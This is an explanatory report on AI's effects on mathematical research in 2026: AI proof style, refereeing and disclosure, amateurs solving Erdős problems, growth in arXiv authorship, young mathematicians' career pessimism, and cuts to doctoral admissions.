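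*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, late 2026) compares AI's proofs with older ones more systematically. The researchers had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, which run from the construction of an equilateral triangle to the five regular solids. For each proposition, an agent received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates and earlier propositions it could cite, but not the traditional proof. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Opus made mistakes in about 2 percent of its proofs at the first attempt, and the two newer models made none.

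Li and colleagues then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. They measured similarity by dividing the number of citations that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C, D and E, they share two out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. Two Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.37 with Heath.

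| Proofs | Average length in words | Share of citations to definitions, postulates and common notions | Share taking a different route from Heath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 314 | 13% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% | 35% |

Li and colleagues call the AI style "building from the ground up". Human mathematicians prove a useful theorem once and then cite it, which saves effort. The models more often went back to the basic material used to prove it. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

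Proposition 18 of Book V shows the contrast. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's version is a proof by contradiction that cites three earlier propositions. The AI proof is a short, direct check of Euclid's definition of equal ratios, which requires that, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. When n is larger than m, m(a + b) exceeds nb exactly when ma exceeds (n − m)b, and the given proportion guarantees the same comparison for c and d. Equality works in the same way. When n is no larger than m, m(a + b) always exceeds nb and m(c + d) always exceeds nd.

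Building a proof from the ground up doesn't always make it harder to read, since a modern reader might well prefer the direct proof. Li and colleagues expect that it usually does, because readers have to follow more links to more distant places, but they did not test this on readers. Part of the gap also comes from how finely the proofs cite. About 68 percent of the Opus proofs followed Heath's route and differed only in this respect, often by naming a postulate that Heath leaves unstated. The gap shrinks, but does not vanish, when they count only citations of other propositions. The comparison also covers only Euclid's geometry, which is far removed from problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

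The experiment does suggest that adding a sentence to the prompt is not enough to get a proof into the form that mathematicians find most useful. People who want that form have to rewrite the proof, as Hairer does, or train models differently. AI may be further along with explanations for the public. On 28 November Casey Dunn, a researcher at Yale, published *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), a clear introduction in eight chapters with interactive diagrams, which Claude Fable 5.2 produced at his request. But good explanations of the hypothesis have existed for decades, and a model can learn from them, whereas nobody had yet written a good explanation of the new proof.

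Mathematicians have also had little reason to do this rewriting, because careers depend mostly on new theorems. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that universities give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they have for solving an open problem. The need for such a proposal suggests that institutions have not yet changed, even if some individuals have.

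### Refereeing and judging what matters

The October manuscripts are a better test of whether people are still needed to judge importance than the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed that the hypothesis was important long before November. The model proved the 372 results in the manuscripts, but readers still had to decide which ones deserved attention.

Good figures on referees' hours are hard to find, but if two referees each spent 20 hours on a result, refereeing all 372 would take roughly 14,880 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The model used about three hours of computing per result. Lean can replace the referees' check of correctness, at least for the 42 percent of results with a complete formal proof, but referees would still have to judge whether each result is new and interesting and whether it credits earlier work.

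Referees are volunteers who get little credit, and Tao notes that refereeing was under strain before AI. He sees the same shortage of people to check proofs on the website that collects Erdős's problems, which has received dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has offered to check and vouch for many of them, and some submitters say they are not qualified to do so. He suggests that journals could use AI to filter out papers with poor verification, missing credits or muddled writing, but he does not think AI can replace human referees.

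Mathematicians probably give more of their attention to choosing problems when trying one takes little effort. Idrissi has used AI to go back through years of notes on questions he had put aside for later. He is no longer limited to the few he has time to attempt alone, but he has to decide which answers are worth finishing and publishing. AI also finds questions that nobody asked it about. In August, Anthropic reported that an attempt to have Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis had produced a different new result about the zeta function. Claude wrote it up as a paper without being asked and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another staff mathematician then examined how the paper related to earlier work. Claude identified the result as worth writing up, which is some evidence of judgement, though from a single case that a company chose to publicise.

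### Disclosure, credit and responsibility

Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026. This does not mean that AI did half of the mathematics, because the count includes every disclosed use, however small or large. Tao disclosed using AI for literature searches, diagrams, autocompletion and converting his slides into an article, while Alpöge disclosed that Claude had found the decisive idea of a proof. The count also misses authors who used AI without disclosing it.

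For a week in September, Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician in Ghent, opened every new paper in two areas he follows and noted whether it contained a statement about AI. He also wrote to a set of authors about their duty to report their methods (De Bie 2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*). Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure because he thinks the integrity of the field depends on it. Disclosure could also save referees some time by showing them which parts to check most carefully, but only if authors say what AI did and not merely that they used it.

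The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is the profession's most prominent attempt to set common rules. It grew out of a September 2025 conference, and a working group spent eight months drafting it before publishing it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The working group wants mathematical organisations to hold AI results to standards that suit their risks, which might mean requiring human descriptions of the central arguments and formal verification where appropriate. It says results should still appear in peer-reviewed publications, which press releases and blog posts cannot replace. The group reserves authorship for people and asks authors to make an active effort to find and cite the work that AI drew on. It holds the human authors alone responsible for whether the arguments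 are correct and adequate and the citations complete.

The Riemann hypothesis proof meets only some of these standards. Alpöge disclosed Claude's role in detail, and the formal verification is as strong as anyone could ask. But he published four pages and some code, without a human description of the central argument. He can answer for the proof's correctness because Lean has checked it, but he can't yet answer for the citations or for whether the explanation is adequate, because he doesn't understand the whole argument. The companies don't all follow the rule on authorship either. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

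Tao suggests a stricter rule, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, Alpöge and Claude have not proved the Riemann hypothesis.

This definition leaves out something that mathematicians gained in November. They had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and as Yates notes, the new proof confirms that work. The conclusions of those theorems now hold without the "if", and the mathematicians who proved them did not need to understand Alpöge's code. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the proof has not yet done everything that a proof usually does, and Tao's rule gives authors a good reason to supply what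 is missing. But it seems more accurate to call it a proof that nobody has explained than to say it is not a proof.

### Are proofs plentiful and understanding scarce?

Tao gives the best-known argument that human effort will move to the later stages. He argues that solving as many open problems as possible is an inadequate goal because people also want solutions to be correct, then readable, then accepted by other mathematicians who use them in their own work, and finally part of the standard theory in textbooks. For centuries, proofs were so hard to find that a mathematician who found one usually advanced all these goals together. AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the others, so proofs pile up that people haven't read or understood. Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

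He thinks the last stage, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", is the most valuable and the least suited to AI, because it depends on a broad consensus that forms slowly. He therefore wants the profession to give more credit for explanation, refereeing and textbook-writing, and less for being the first to find a proof. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly propose that departments choose people more by their talks, discussions and oral examinations, and that mathematicians spend time synthesising AI's results and repairing the existing literature.

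*Math after AI*, a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, gives the main reply, which is that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, explain or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". In the blogger's view, open problems became the test of AI partly because solving one is an easy way to show that one's work is new, and this does not mean that AI can do nothing else. The post also predicts that people will keep up with AI's findings because new abstractions compress old knowledge. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took generations of brilliant people to develop. AI could produce such abstractions too, and people might skip some steps of a proof, just as they no longer check a computer's multiplication.

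The record since August supports the reply on some stages. AI has formalized the largest proofs, helped to cut one of them to less than a two-hundredth of its length, and drafted most of the guides. Tao expects AI's exposition to improve as well. His argument is strongest about acceptance, where the goal is for people to understand something, which AI cannot do for them. But AI could still write the explanation that makes a theorem easy to accept. If it did, mathematicians would still read and study mathematics but would lose much of the work of writing it up. Whether anyone would pay them to read is a separate question. The blogger does not want to remove people from research, and argues that it would be unwise to let machines choose the questions because human curiosity has so often led to useful discoveries. That argument for keeping people involved applies whether or not they choose better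 questions than machines.

### Evidence that would settle it

Time logs like those Gans recommends would show whether the hours mathematicians save on proofs go into explanation and choosing problems. People would have to keep the logs for several years because, as in Knuth's case, a division of labour that looks natural in February can be out of date by October.

Explanation is also easy to test directly. Researchers could give graduate students either a specialist's or the best AI's account of a new theorem, without saying which, and then test whether they can explain the main idea and use it on a related problem. If students keep learning more from the specialists' accounts as models improve, explaining will remain a job for people. Li and colleagues' measures of citation and length cannot settle this, because they don't show what a reader learns.

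To compare how well mathematicians and AI systems choose problems, each could draw up a list of questions, and five years later a panel could judge which answers other people had used. Journals could help track changes in refereeing by publishing how many submissions they receive, how long reviews take and how often they reject a correct paper for being uninteresting. A rise in the rate of such rejections would mean that judgement was becoming a larger share of the work.

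The Riemann hypothesis will provide some of this evidence anyway, because number theorists will eventually settle on a version of the proof to teach their students. If people write that version after months of seminars like Thorne's, that would support Tao's view. If Claude or a rival produces it next spring and specialists simply adopt it, mathematicians will have spent only a few months explaining the proof, the kind of work that was supposed to replace proving theorems.

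## Does AI let more people do mathematics?

AI could reduce the work available to professional mathematicians and still let more people take part in research. Amateurs might use it to solve open problems, mathematicians to work in fields they never studied, and scientists to get proofs without asking a mathematician. Volunteers might also use it to contribute to large formalization projects. The evidence is much stronger for amateurs than for the other three groups.

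### Amateurs and the Erdős problems

A website drew amateurs to Erdős's problems before AI could help much. Thomas Bloom started it in 2023 as a list for his own use and added a comment section in August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade ago, posted progress on Problem 1102 that November without using AI. In the comments, Terence Tao pointed out what he thought was a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was correct.

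AI first contributed by finding existing solutions. Erdős scattered his problems across more than a thousand papers, and the solutions are scattered too, so Bloom's list sometimes shows a problem as open decades after someone solved it. In late 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that they had found published solutions to ten such problems. Scientific American later reported that AI had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mostly through literature searches.

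In December 2025 two friends in their early twenties began giving batches of Erdős problems to ChatGPT. Kevin Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price had studied some mathematics at college before leaving. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts as if the problem were easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

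By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had found a solution to Erdős Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, checked the solution formally, and Terence Tao vouched that the AI had worked autonomously. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched and found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. Similar searches did find earlier solutions to other problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team.

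*From Solvers to Research* counts the entries up to 30 June 2026 in Tao's public record of AI's work on the problems. For 81 problems, AI produced a result with little human help, and nobody knew of a comparable one at the time. People later found comparable work in the literature for 24 of these, about 30 percent. The record also lists 116 problems on which people and AI collaborated. The entries include partial, wrong and unverified results, so these are not counts of solutions. The categories also do not separate amateurs from professionals.

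Bloom's list had about 420 solved problems at the end of October 2025 and 565 the following August, a rise of about 145 in about ten months. In the twenty months before September 2025, only 111 problems changed from open to solved. The comparison exaggerates the speed-up somewhat, because Bloom kept adding problems and some of those may already have been solved.

Until May 2026, hobbyists did better than companies. Google DeepMind tried its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It found solutions to 13, but only four or five were new, depending on who is counting. Bloom was surprised that most new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models.

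One of their more significant results was on Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. In a primitive set, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, no number divides another. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a ln a) for each number a in it, where ln is the natural logarithm. The set above scores 0.721 + 0.124 + 0.051 + 0.016, or about 0.91. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher. Erdős also guessed that the highest possible score falls towards 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Lichtman tried to prove this and got stuck.

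Price, an amateur, did not know the history of the 60-year-old problem he gave to GPT-5.4 Pro in April. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the proof came from a single prompt. Earlier attempts had all started with the same standard moves, but the model used a formula that was well known in related areas. Price thought the answer looked right but could not check it, so he sent it to Barreto, who contacted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor", and he and Tao had to work out its main idea and shorten it. In May they published a paper with Price and Barreto among the co-authors. The problem might have stayed open for years if Price had not tried it, but he relied on others to check and understand the proof.

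Few amateurs find experts so willing to help, and Bloom says that some now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody will read. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problems site to get other work done. The site needs experts to tell new results from old or wrong ones, so AI may be bringing in amateurs while driving away the experts they depend on.

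### Working outside a specialty

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress in July 2026. They most often mentioned using AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help with his problem. Now he uses AI to find the results he needs and reads those. He also has it fill gaps in his proofs, but only after he has decided on the project's topic and methods. Unlike Price, he knows enough to tell whether AI's answers fit his plan.

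Yang-Hui He, a string theorist, has worked in more fields. In 2017 he took an online course in machine learning, then found that a simple neural network could predict properties of Calabi–Yau manifolds, high-dimensional shapes that are important in string theory. Since then he has looked for patterns in data with number theorists, combinatorialists and several kinds of geometer, as he told Bischoff in *Can AI make mathematics more human?* Because he worked with specialists in each field, his case is better evidence that AI helps specialists collaborate than that it lets people work without them.

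Mathematicians are publishing more papers alone, as we would expect if AI let them manage without collaborators. Contaldi (2026) studied submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before journals review them. The number of single-author mathematics papers rose 70 percent between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while the number with several authors rose 33 percent. But the increase could also come from professors giving AI work they would once have given to students, and arXiv's records don't show how much each explanation contributes.

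### Scientists without a mathematician

Published cases of a scientist using AI to prove a theorem without a mathematician's help are hard to find. Contaldi's own paper is perhaps the nearest, although it contains statistics and no proofs. On 22 October 2026 Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to analyse how AI agents had affected arXiv submissions. Claude collected the data, fitted the models, drew the figures and wrote a complete draft in about three and three-quarter hours, with some 60 messages from him. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week. He chose the questions and reviewed the analysis, which a physicist has the training to do.

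Proofs are hard for non-mathematicians to review. Even if AI gave a biologist a formal proof of a theorem about her epidemic model, she would have to check that the formal statement matched what she meant, and few biologists read Lean. Some non-mathematicians may also be using AI to prove theorems without attracting notice, since the theorem would be one step in a paper about something else.

### Formalization projects

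Formalization suits volunteers because Lean checks every contribution, so the organisers don't have to trust the person who sent it. AI now allows one person to do what might have needed a team. *From Solvers to Research* describes a project in which Miller formalized a derivation of the Vlasov equation, which physicists use to model large numbers of interacting particles. A mathematician had to understand the derivation, choose the definitions, divide up the argument and decide how to handle gaps in Lean's library, but an AI agent wrote the code.

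AI also takes over the small jobs through which newcomers used to join, as it did in the sphere-packing project. Nobody seems to have counted contributors before and after AI agents arrived, so it is unclear whether these projects now involve more or fewer people.

### How many new people are there?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, monthly mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 3,945 to 8,203, and the number of different author names rose from 8,267 to 13,536. In Contaldi's figures, this 2.08-fold increase in papers is the product of a 1.64-fold increase in authors, a 1.14-fold increase in papers per author, and a factor of 1.11 from smaller teams. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the growth came from the increase in authors.

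But the extra names in a month may belong to existing mathematicians who are posting more often. Suppose that 100,000 people each post one paper every twelve months, so that about 8,300 names appear in any month. If AI lets the same people post one every seven months, about 14,300 names appear each month without any new mathematicians.

Counting over a longer period reduces this problem. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted everyone who posted a mathematics paper between January and August of each year.

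| January–August | Papers | Author names | Single-author papers | Names on five or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27,703 | 44,432 | 7,402 | 974 |
| 2024 | 30,146 | 47,993 | 7,906 | 1,150 |
| 2025 | 31,613 | 50,302 | 8,450 | 1,234 |
| 2026 | 42,236 | 58,930 | 13,070 | 2,241 |

The number of names rose 17 percent in 2026, after rising 8 and 5 percent in the two previous years. If it had grown at either of those rates, 2026 would have had roughly 4,600 to 6,200 fewer names. That difference is probably the best available estimate of how many extra people took part, but it includes established mathematicians who would otherwise have posted nothing in those months.

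In 2026, 267 newcomers appeared on five or more papers, up from 90 in 2025. Newcomers here are names that had appeared on no papers in the same months of the previous two years. It's unclear from the records how many were amateurs, because only 702 of the 42,236 papers gave an affiliation, and only four described an author as independent or unaffiliated.

AI is the most likely cause of the surge, though neither study proves it. Nee and colleagues compared mathematics with a weighted average of other subjects. The average had tracked mathematics closely until the end of 2025, but mathematics was 11.9 percent above it in 2026. People in those subjects use AI too, so the comparison may understate AI's effect.

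Nobody seems to have published figures on how many mathematics authors are publishing for the first time, or on which countries mathematics authors come from. The nearest figures cover only people who disclose using AI. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) found 1,712 papers from March to 20 August 2026 whose authors said that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as constructing a proof. Among authors whose country they could identify, weighted by team size, 33.7 percent were at American institutions, 32.9 percent at Chinese ones and 7.7 percent at British ones. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Science and Technology of China, Stanford and Peking University had the most papers, so the heaviest users were at places already strong in mathematics. Without the same breakdown for all mathematics papers, we can't tell from these shares whether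 AI is spreading research to new countries.

The number of AI users depends on how use is defined. Jin and colleagues estimated that 14 percent of papers in August used AI substantively, while Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

arXiv has made entry harder. In late 2025 and January 2026 it expanded its endorsement rules, under which an established author vouches for a newcomer. Nee and colleagues note that such rules reduce abuse but raise barriers for independent scholars. Since 1 October each submitter may post only two new papers a month. Submissions in all subjects still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv's public records don't identify the submitting account, but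 arXiv could use its internal records to publish how many people post their first mathematics paper each month.

### Who can afford it?

Barreto and Price started with a free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Neckrasov pays $200 a month, which is a lot for a student. The strongest systems have not been for sale, so an amateur could not have produced OpenAI's October results, let alone paid for the Navier–Stokes proof.

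Access to slightly weaker models has become cheap very quickly, though. In the third batch of First Proof, in October 2026, thirty experts graded five systems on ten unpublished research problems. ProofCouncil passed nine for a total of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, with one request per problem, passed seven for $36. Ten weeks earlier, Astra had been the unreleased model behind OpenAI's ten advances. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra is much less reliable on hard open problems.

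Someone who can't tell which three of ten AI answers are wrong can't safely use the other seven, even at $3.60 a problem. Professional mathematicians can usually tell, or know a colleague who can. Amateurs may therefore find it harder to get an expert to check an answer than to get access to a good model.

University researchers already get a lot from commercial models. In the papers they studied, Jin and colleagues found claims to have fully resolved 510 named open problems. One is Bellman's lost-in-a-forest problem from 1956, which asks for the shortest path certain to lead a lost hiker out of a forest of known shape. The researchers who claim to have solved it credit Claude and GPT models. Jin and colleagues relied on the papers' own descriptions and did not check the mathematics, so the number actually resolved is probably lower.

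### Do more people study fewer questions?

Even if AI lets more people do mathematics, they could end up working on a narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in a 2026 *Nature* study. As Nee and colleagues summarise it, researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their own projects 1.37 years earlier than similar researchers who did not. However, AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics and prompted 22 percent less follow-on engagement between scientists. One plausible reason is that AI works best on subjects with plenty of data, so researchers move towards them.

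These are associations, and they may arise only because ambitious scientists adopted AI sooner. The study also left out mathematics, where data matters less. But mathematicians could have a similar reason to move towards questions that AI handles well. Combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging objects, accounts for 10 percent of the papers that Jin and colleagues collected but 23 percent of those with substantive AI use. The shares for numerical analysis are 7 percent and 2 percent. Amateurs' work is probably even more concentrated in a few fields, since many of them choose problems from Bloom's list, which is mostly number theory, combinatorics and graph theory.

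The growth in papers has been much broader. Nee and colleagues found increases in 29 of 30 subfields, and Contaldi found that the number of differential geometry papers nearly tripled in a year, a faster increase than in combinatorics. Neither study measured variety within a subfield, so a hundred papers on variants of one Erdős problem would count the same as a hundred papers on unrelated questions.

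### Using, producing and understanding mathematics

AI most clearly helps more people use mathematical results. Yang-Hui He recalls a colleague's technical question about the monster group, an enormous structure in the theory of symmetry. A language model found the answer in a theorem from an old treatise. He thinks they would never have found it with ordinary search tools. People who can't follow a proof can also rely on a theorem that Lean has checked, as long as they understand its statement.

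More people are also producing results, but the amateurs' role may not last. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist whom Haggstrom quotes in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, thinks a language model now has a good chance of spotting an easy argument that people have missed. Price succeeded partly because hardly anyone had yet given such problems to a strong model. In October OpenAI worked through its own list of problems and didn't need anyone to forward the answers. Amateurs could turn to questions that no company has listed, but finding a good one usually takes more knowledge than copying one from a website.

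The least clear question is whether AI helps more people understand mathematics. In his conversation with Koberda, Kontorovich believes that someone who lives far from any expert can now learn advanced mathematics from an AI at a public library. He thinks most people won't learn this way, because they want to learn from and alongside other people. He cites the unpopularity of remote schooling during the pandemic and the failure of massive online courses. Koberda is less sure, since an AI might one day be better company than most people. Remote schooling is also weak evidence about adults who chose the subject themselves.

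Van Doorn is one of those adults. He says current AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, and that most of the credit for many of his recent papers should go to them. But he works through each idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it, and he thinks his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. He used to struggle alone in his room, but now people write to him suggesting problems to work on together. He is doing mathematics by any reasonable standard. That is harder to say of Price, who admits he doesn't know enough to check the proofs he obtains.

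## What is happening to jobs, doctoral places and morale?

Unlike van Doorn, who earns his living outside mathematics, most doctoral students and postdocs hope to make a career in it, and by the autumn of 2026 many doubted that they could. There is good evidence of their pessimism, but much less that universities have cut jobs or doctoral places because of AI. This is partly because American universities had begun cutting doctoral places in 2025, when AI could not yet prove much.

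### A survey of young mathematicians

On 29 October 2026 three mathematics doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Dora Woodruff, published a survey of graduate students and postdocs. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, they had planned a small questionnaire within their department to help them write to the faculty about the trouble AI was causing. It spread beyond the department, and 268 people at nearly 60 institutions answered anonymously. Most were graduate students, and most were in the United States.

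The main question was whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, dates the start of this period to about mid-July, so it includes OpenAI's ten results in August and the Navier–Stokes proof in September, but not the Riemann hypothesis. The table combines his figures with those in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. The percentages exclude people who skipped a question.

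| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a post that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Respondents used AI a great deal anyway. Among those who described their use, 85 percent searched the literature with it, 68 percent looked for mistakes, 54 percent had it prove particular results and 13 percent had it write complete proofs. More than 60 percent of users paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear that others will publish first.

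The written answers help to explain the mood. One respondent compared the $40,000 annual cost of a postdoc with $2,000 of AI tokens for a professor, and thought a university would obviously choose the tokens. A research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, on the understanding that nobody would use AI on it. A few days later the visitor emailed the group an AI-generated proof. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work or listing open questions at the end of their papers. Others said their supervisors send them AI proofs to check or tell them to ask the AI.

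More than half of respondents said they would rather leave mathematics than spend their careers digesting and explaining AI's proofs. This casts doubt on the hope that people will move from proving to explaining, because these are the people who would have to move. Asked why they chose mathematics, more of them named deep understanding and the creation or appreciation of beauty than problem-solving. One compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which a person can cross safely without spending the time in the valley needed to learn why it had to stand there. Others doubted that anyone would pay many young people to explain proofs, or that AI would leave them this work for long.

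Older mathematicians seem less worried. Many of those who spoke to Understanding AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Jeremy Avigad said there that people early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. In August Coda Story quoted Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, who had written that language models are "an existential threat to the mathematical community." On 10 September Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, warned students at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience of about 150 students, postdocs and professors reacted with anger and interrupted every slide with questions.

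### How far to trust the survey

Woodruff and her colleagues stress that people chose whether to take part and that the sample does not represent all mathematicians. Nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire and ignored it. A student who is upset about AI is probably more likely to respond than one who isn't. If people whose plans had worsened were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 54 percent, not 70. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 37 percent.

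The main question also recorded the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose 100 students each thought in July that they had an 80 percent chance of staying. If 70 of them now say 70 percent, 9 say 90 percent and the rest haven't changed their minds, we should expect about 74 to stay instead of 80. If the 70 now say 20 percent, we should expect about 39 to stay, but the answers to the main question would be the same.

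Although 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, no more than 8 percent had decided to do so.

Young scientists can become discouraged for reasons other than AI, as a survey in biomedicine shows. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed doctoral students and postdocs in March 2025, soon after the federal government began terminating research grants. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had felt that way six months earlier. The sample is sounder than one recruited through people's grievances, because the researchers already had a list of 13,240 people from a study of how laboratories are run, but only 916 gave complete answers.

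Budget cuts probably don't explain most of the mathematicians' answers. The cuts had been going on for about a year and a half by July 2026, and the question covered only the months after that, when AI's results were the big news in mathematics. But the questionnaire was about AI, which would have made respondents think of AI, and their worries about AI and funding overlap. Nearly 70 percent feared that money for basic mathematics was moving to private AI laboratories.

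### Doctoral places at Dartmouth and George Washington

In November 2026 Dartmouth College stopped admissions to its doctoral program in mathematics for 2027–28. The program usually takes seven to nine students a year. 孙 (2026) reports in a Chinese science newspaper (*“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*) that the mathematics faculty learned of the decision on 6 November, less than six weeks before the application deadline. The college will not read the applications it has already received. Current students keep their five years of funding.

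Dartmouth's official reason is that it is reviewing the mathematics department and wants to reconsider how it allocates resources for graduate education. It has not said when the review will end or whether admissions will resume. The head of department told students he did not expect the college to reverse the decision.

A Dartmouth mathematics professor who asked 孙 not to name them gave other reasons, starting with weaker federal support for theoretical research and an administration that now prefers interdisciplinary work and AI. The professor also thought that AI was undermining the traditional doctorate, in which students learn by proving things on their own, and that administrators would ask why they should keep paying for it. By the professor's estimate, each doctorate costs the college at least $500,000 over five years, so a group of eight would cost about $4 million. D'Agostino (2026),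 a graduate of the program, notes in the column *It Is a Small Math Program* that the college is trying to cut $50 million from its spending.

AI may have made an expensive program harder to defend, but the only evidence for that is one anonymous professor's opinion. A college that needed to save money could have made the same decision without AI.

AI had even less to do with the pause at George Washington University, in Washington, D.C. The university announced in January 2026 that it would admit nobody to five doctoral programs, including mathematics, for 2026–27. The announcement came four months before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to a news report reproduced in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in Wind Part 240* (2026), a spokesperson blamed financial difficulties. International students had fallen to about 13 percent of the university's enrolment.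 By limiting new commitments, the university hoped to make sure it could pay its existing doctoral students. In May its *Update on the FY27 Budget* (2026) warned staff to expect further falls in enrolment. Even so, the mathematics department plans to offer fully funded places again for autumn 2027.

### Doctoral places across the country

The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, collected admissions figures from 55 of its members. Across all subjects, they offered 15 percent fewer doctoral places for autumn 2026 than for the year before, when the number had also fallen substantially. Miller and Smith, two of the association's vice presidents, blame falling and unpredictable federal research funding in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*. A doctorate takes five or six years, and universities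 hesitate to take on students when they don't know whether their grants will last that long. Some universities now let departments admit only students whose funding is secure.

The association lobbies for federal research money, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the dates support it. Universities make most of their offers between January and April, before AI's big results of 2026. Applications from Americans also rose 3 percent from the year before, which suggests that students were not giving up on research. International applications fell 21 percent, which Miller and Smith attribute partly to immigration policy and partly to recruitment by universities elsewhere.

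These figures count offers, not students who enrolled, as the University of Arizona's *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* notes. Arizona made 1 percent more offers, so the cuts were not universal. The association did not give a separate figure for mathematics. Program cuts eliminated 200 American doctoral places in mathematics that year, according to a June essay in Boston Review.

Other subjects have lost doctoral places for reasons that cannot involve AI proving theorems. In September 2025 Harvard said it would admit far fewer doctoral students because of uncertain research funding and a higher endowment tax, according to JNS's *Doctoral program admissions at Harvard down significantly due to financial constraints*. *Students Defer Grad School* (2025) puts the cuts over two years at 75 percent in science and 60 percent in the arts and humanities. Temple University will admit nobody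 to nine liberal arts programs for 2027–28, including the country's oldest doctorate in African American studies, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Temple University Pauses Admissions to Its Doctoral Program in African American Studies* (2026).

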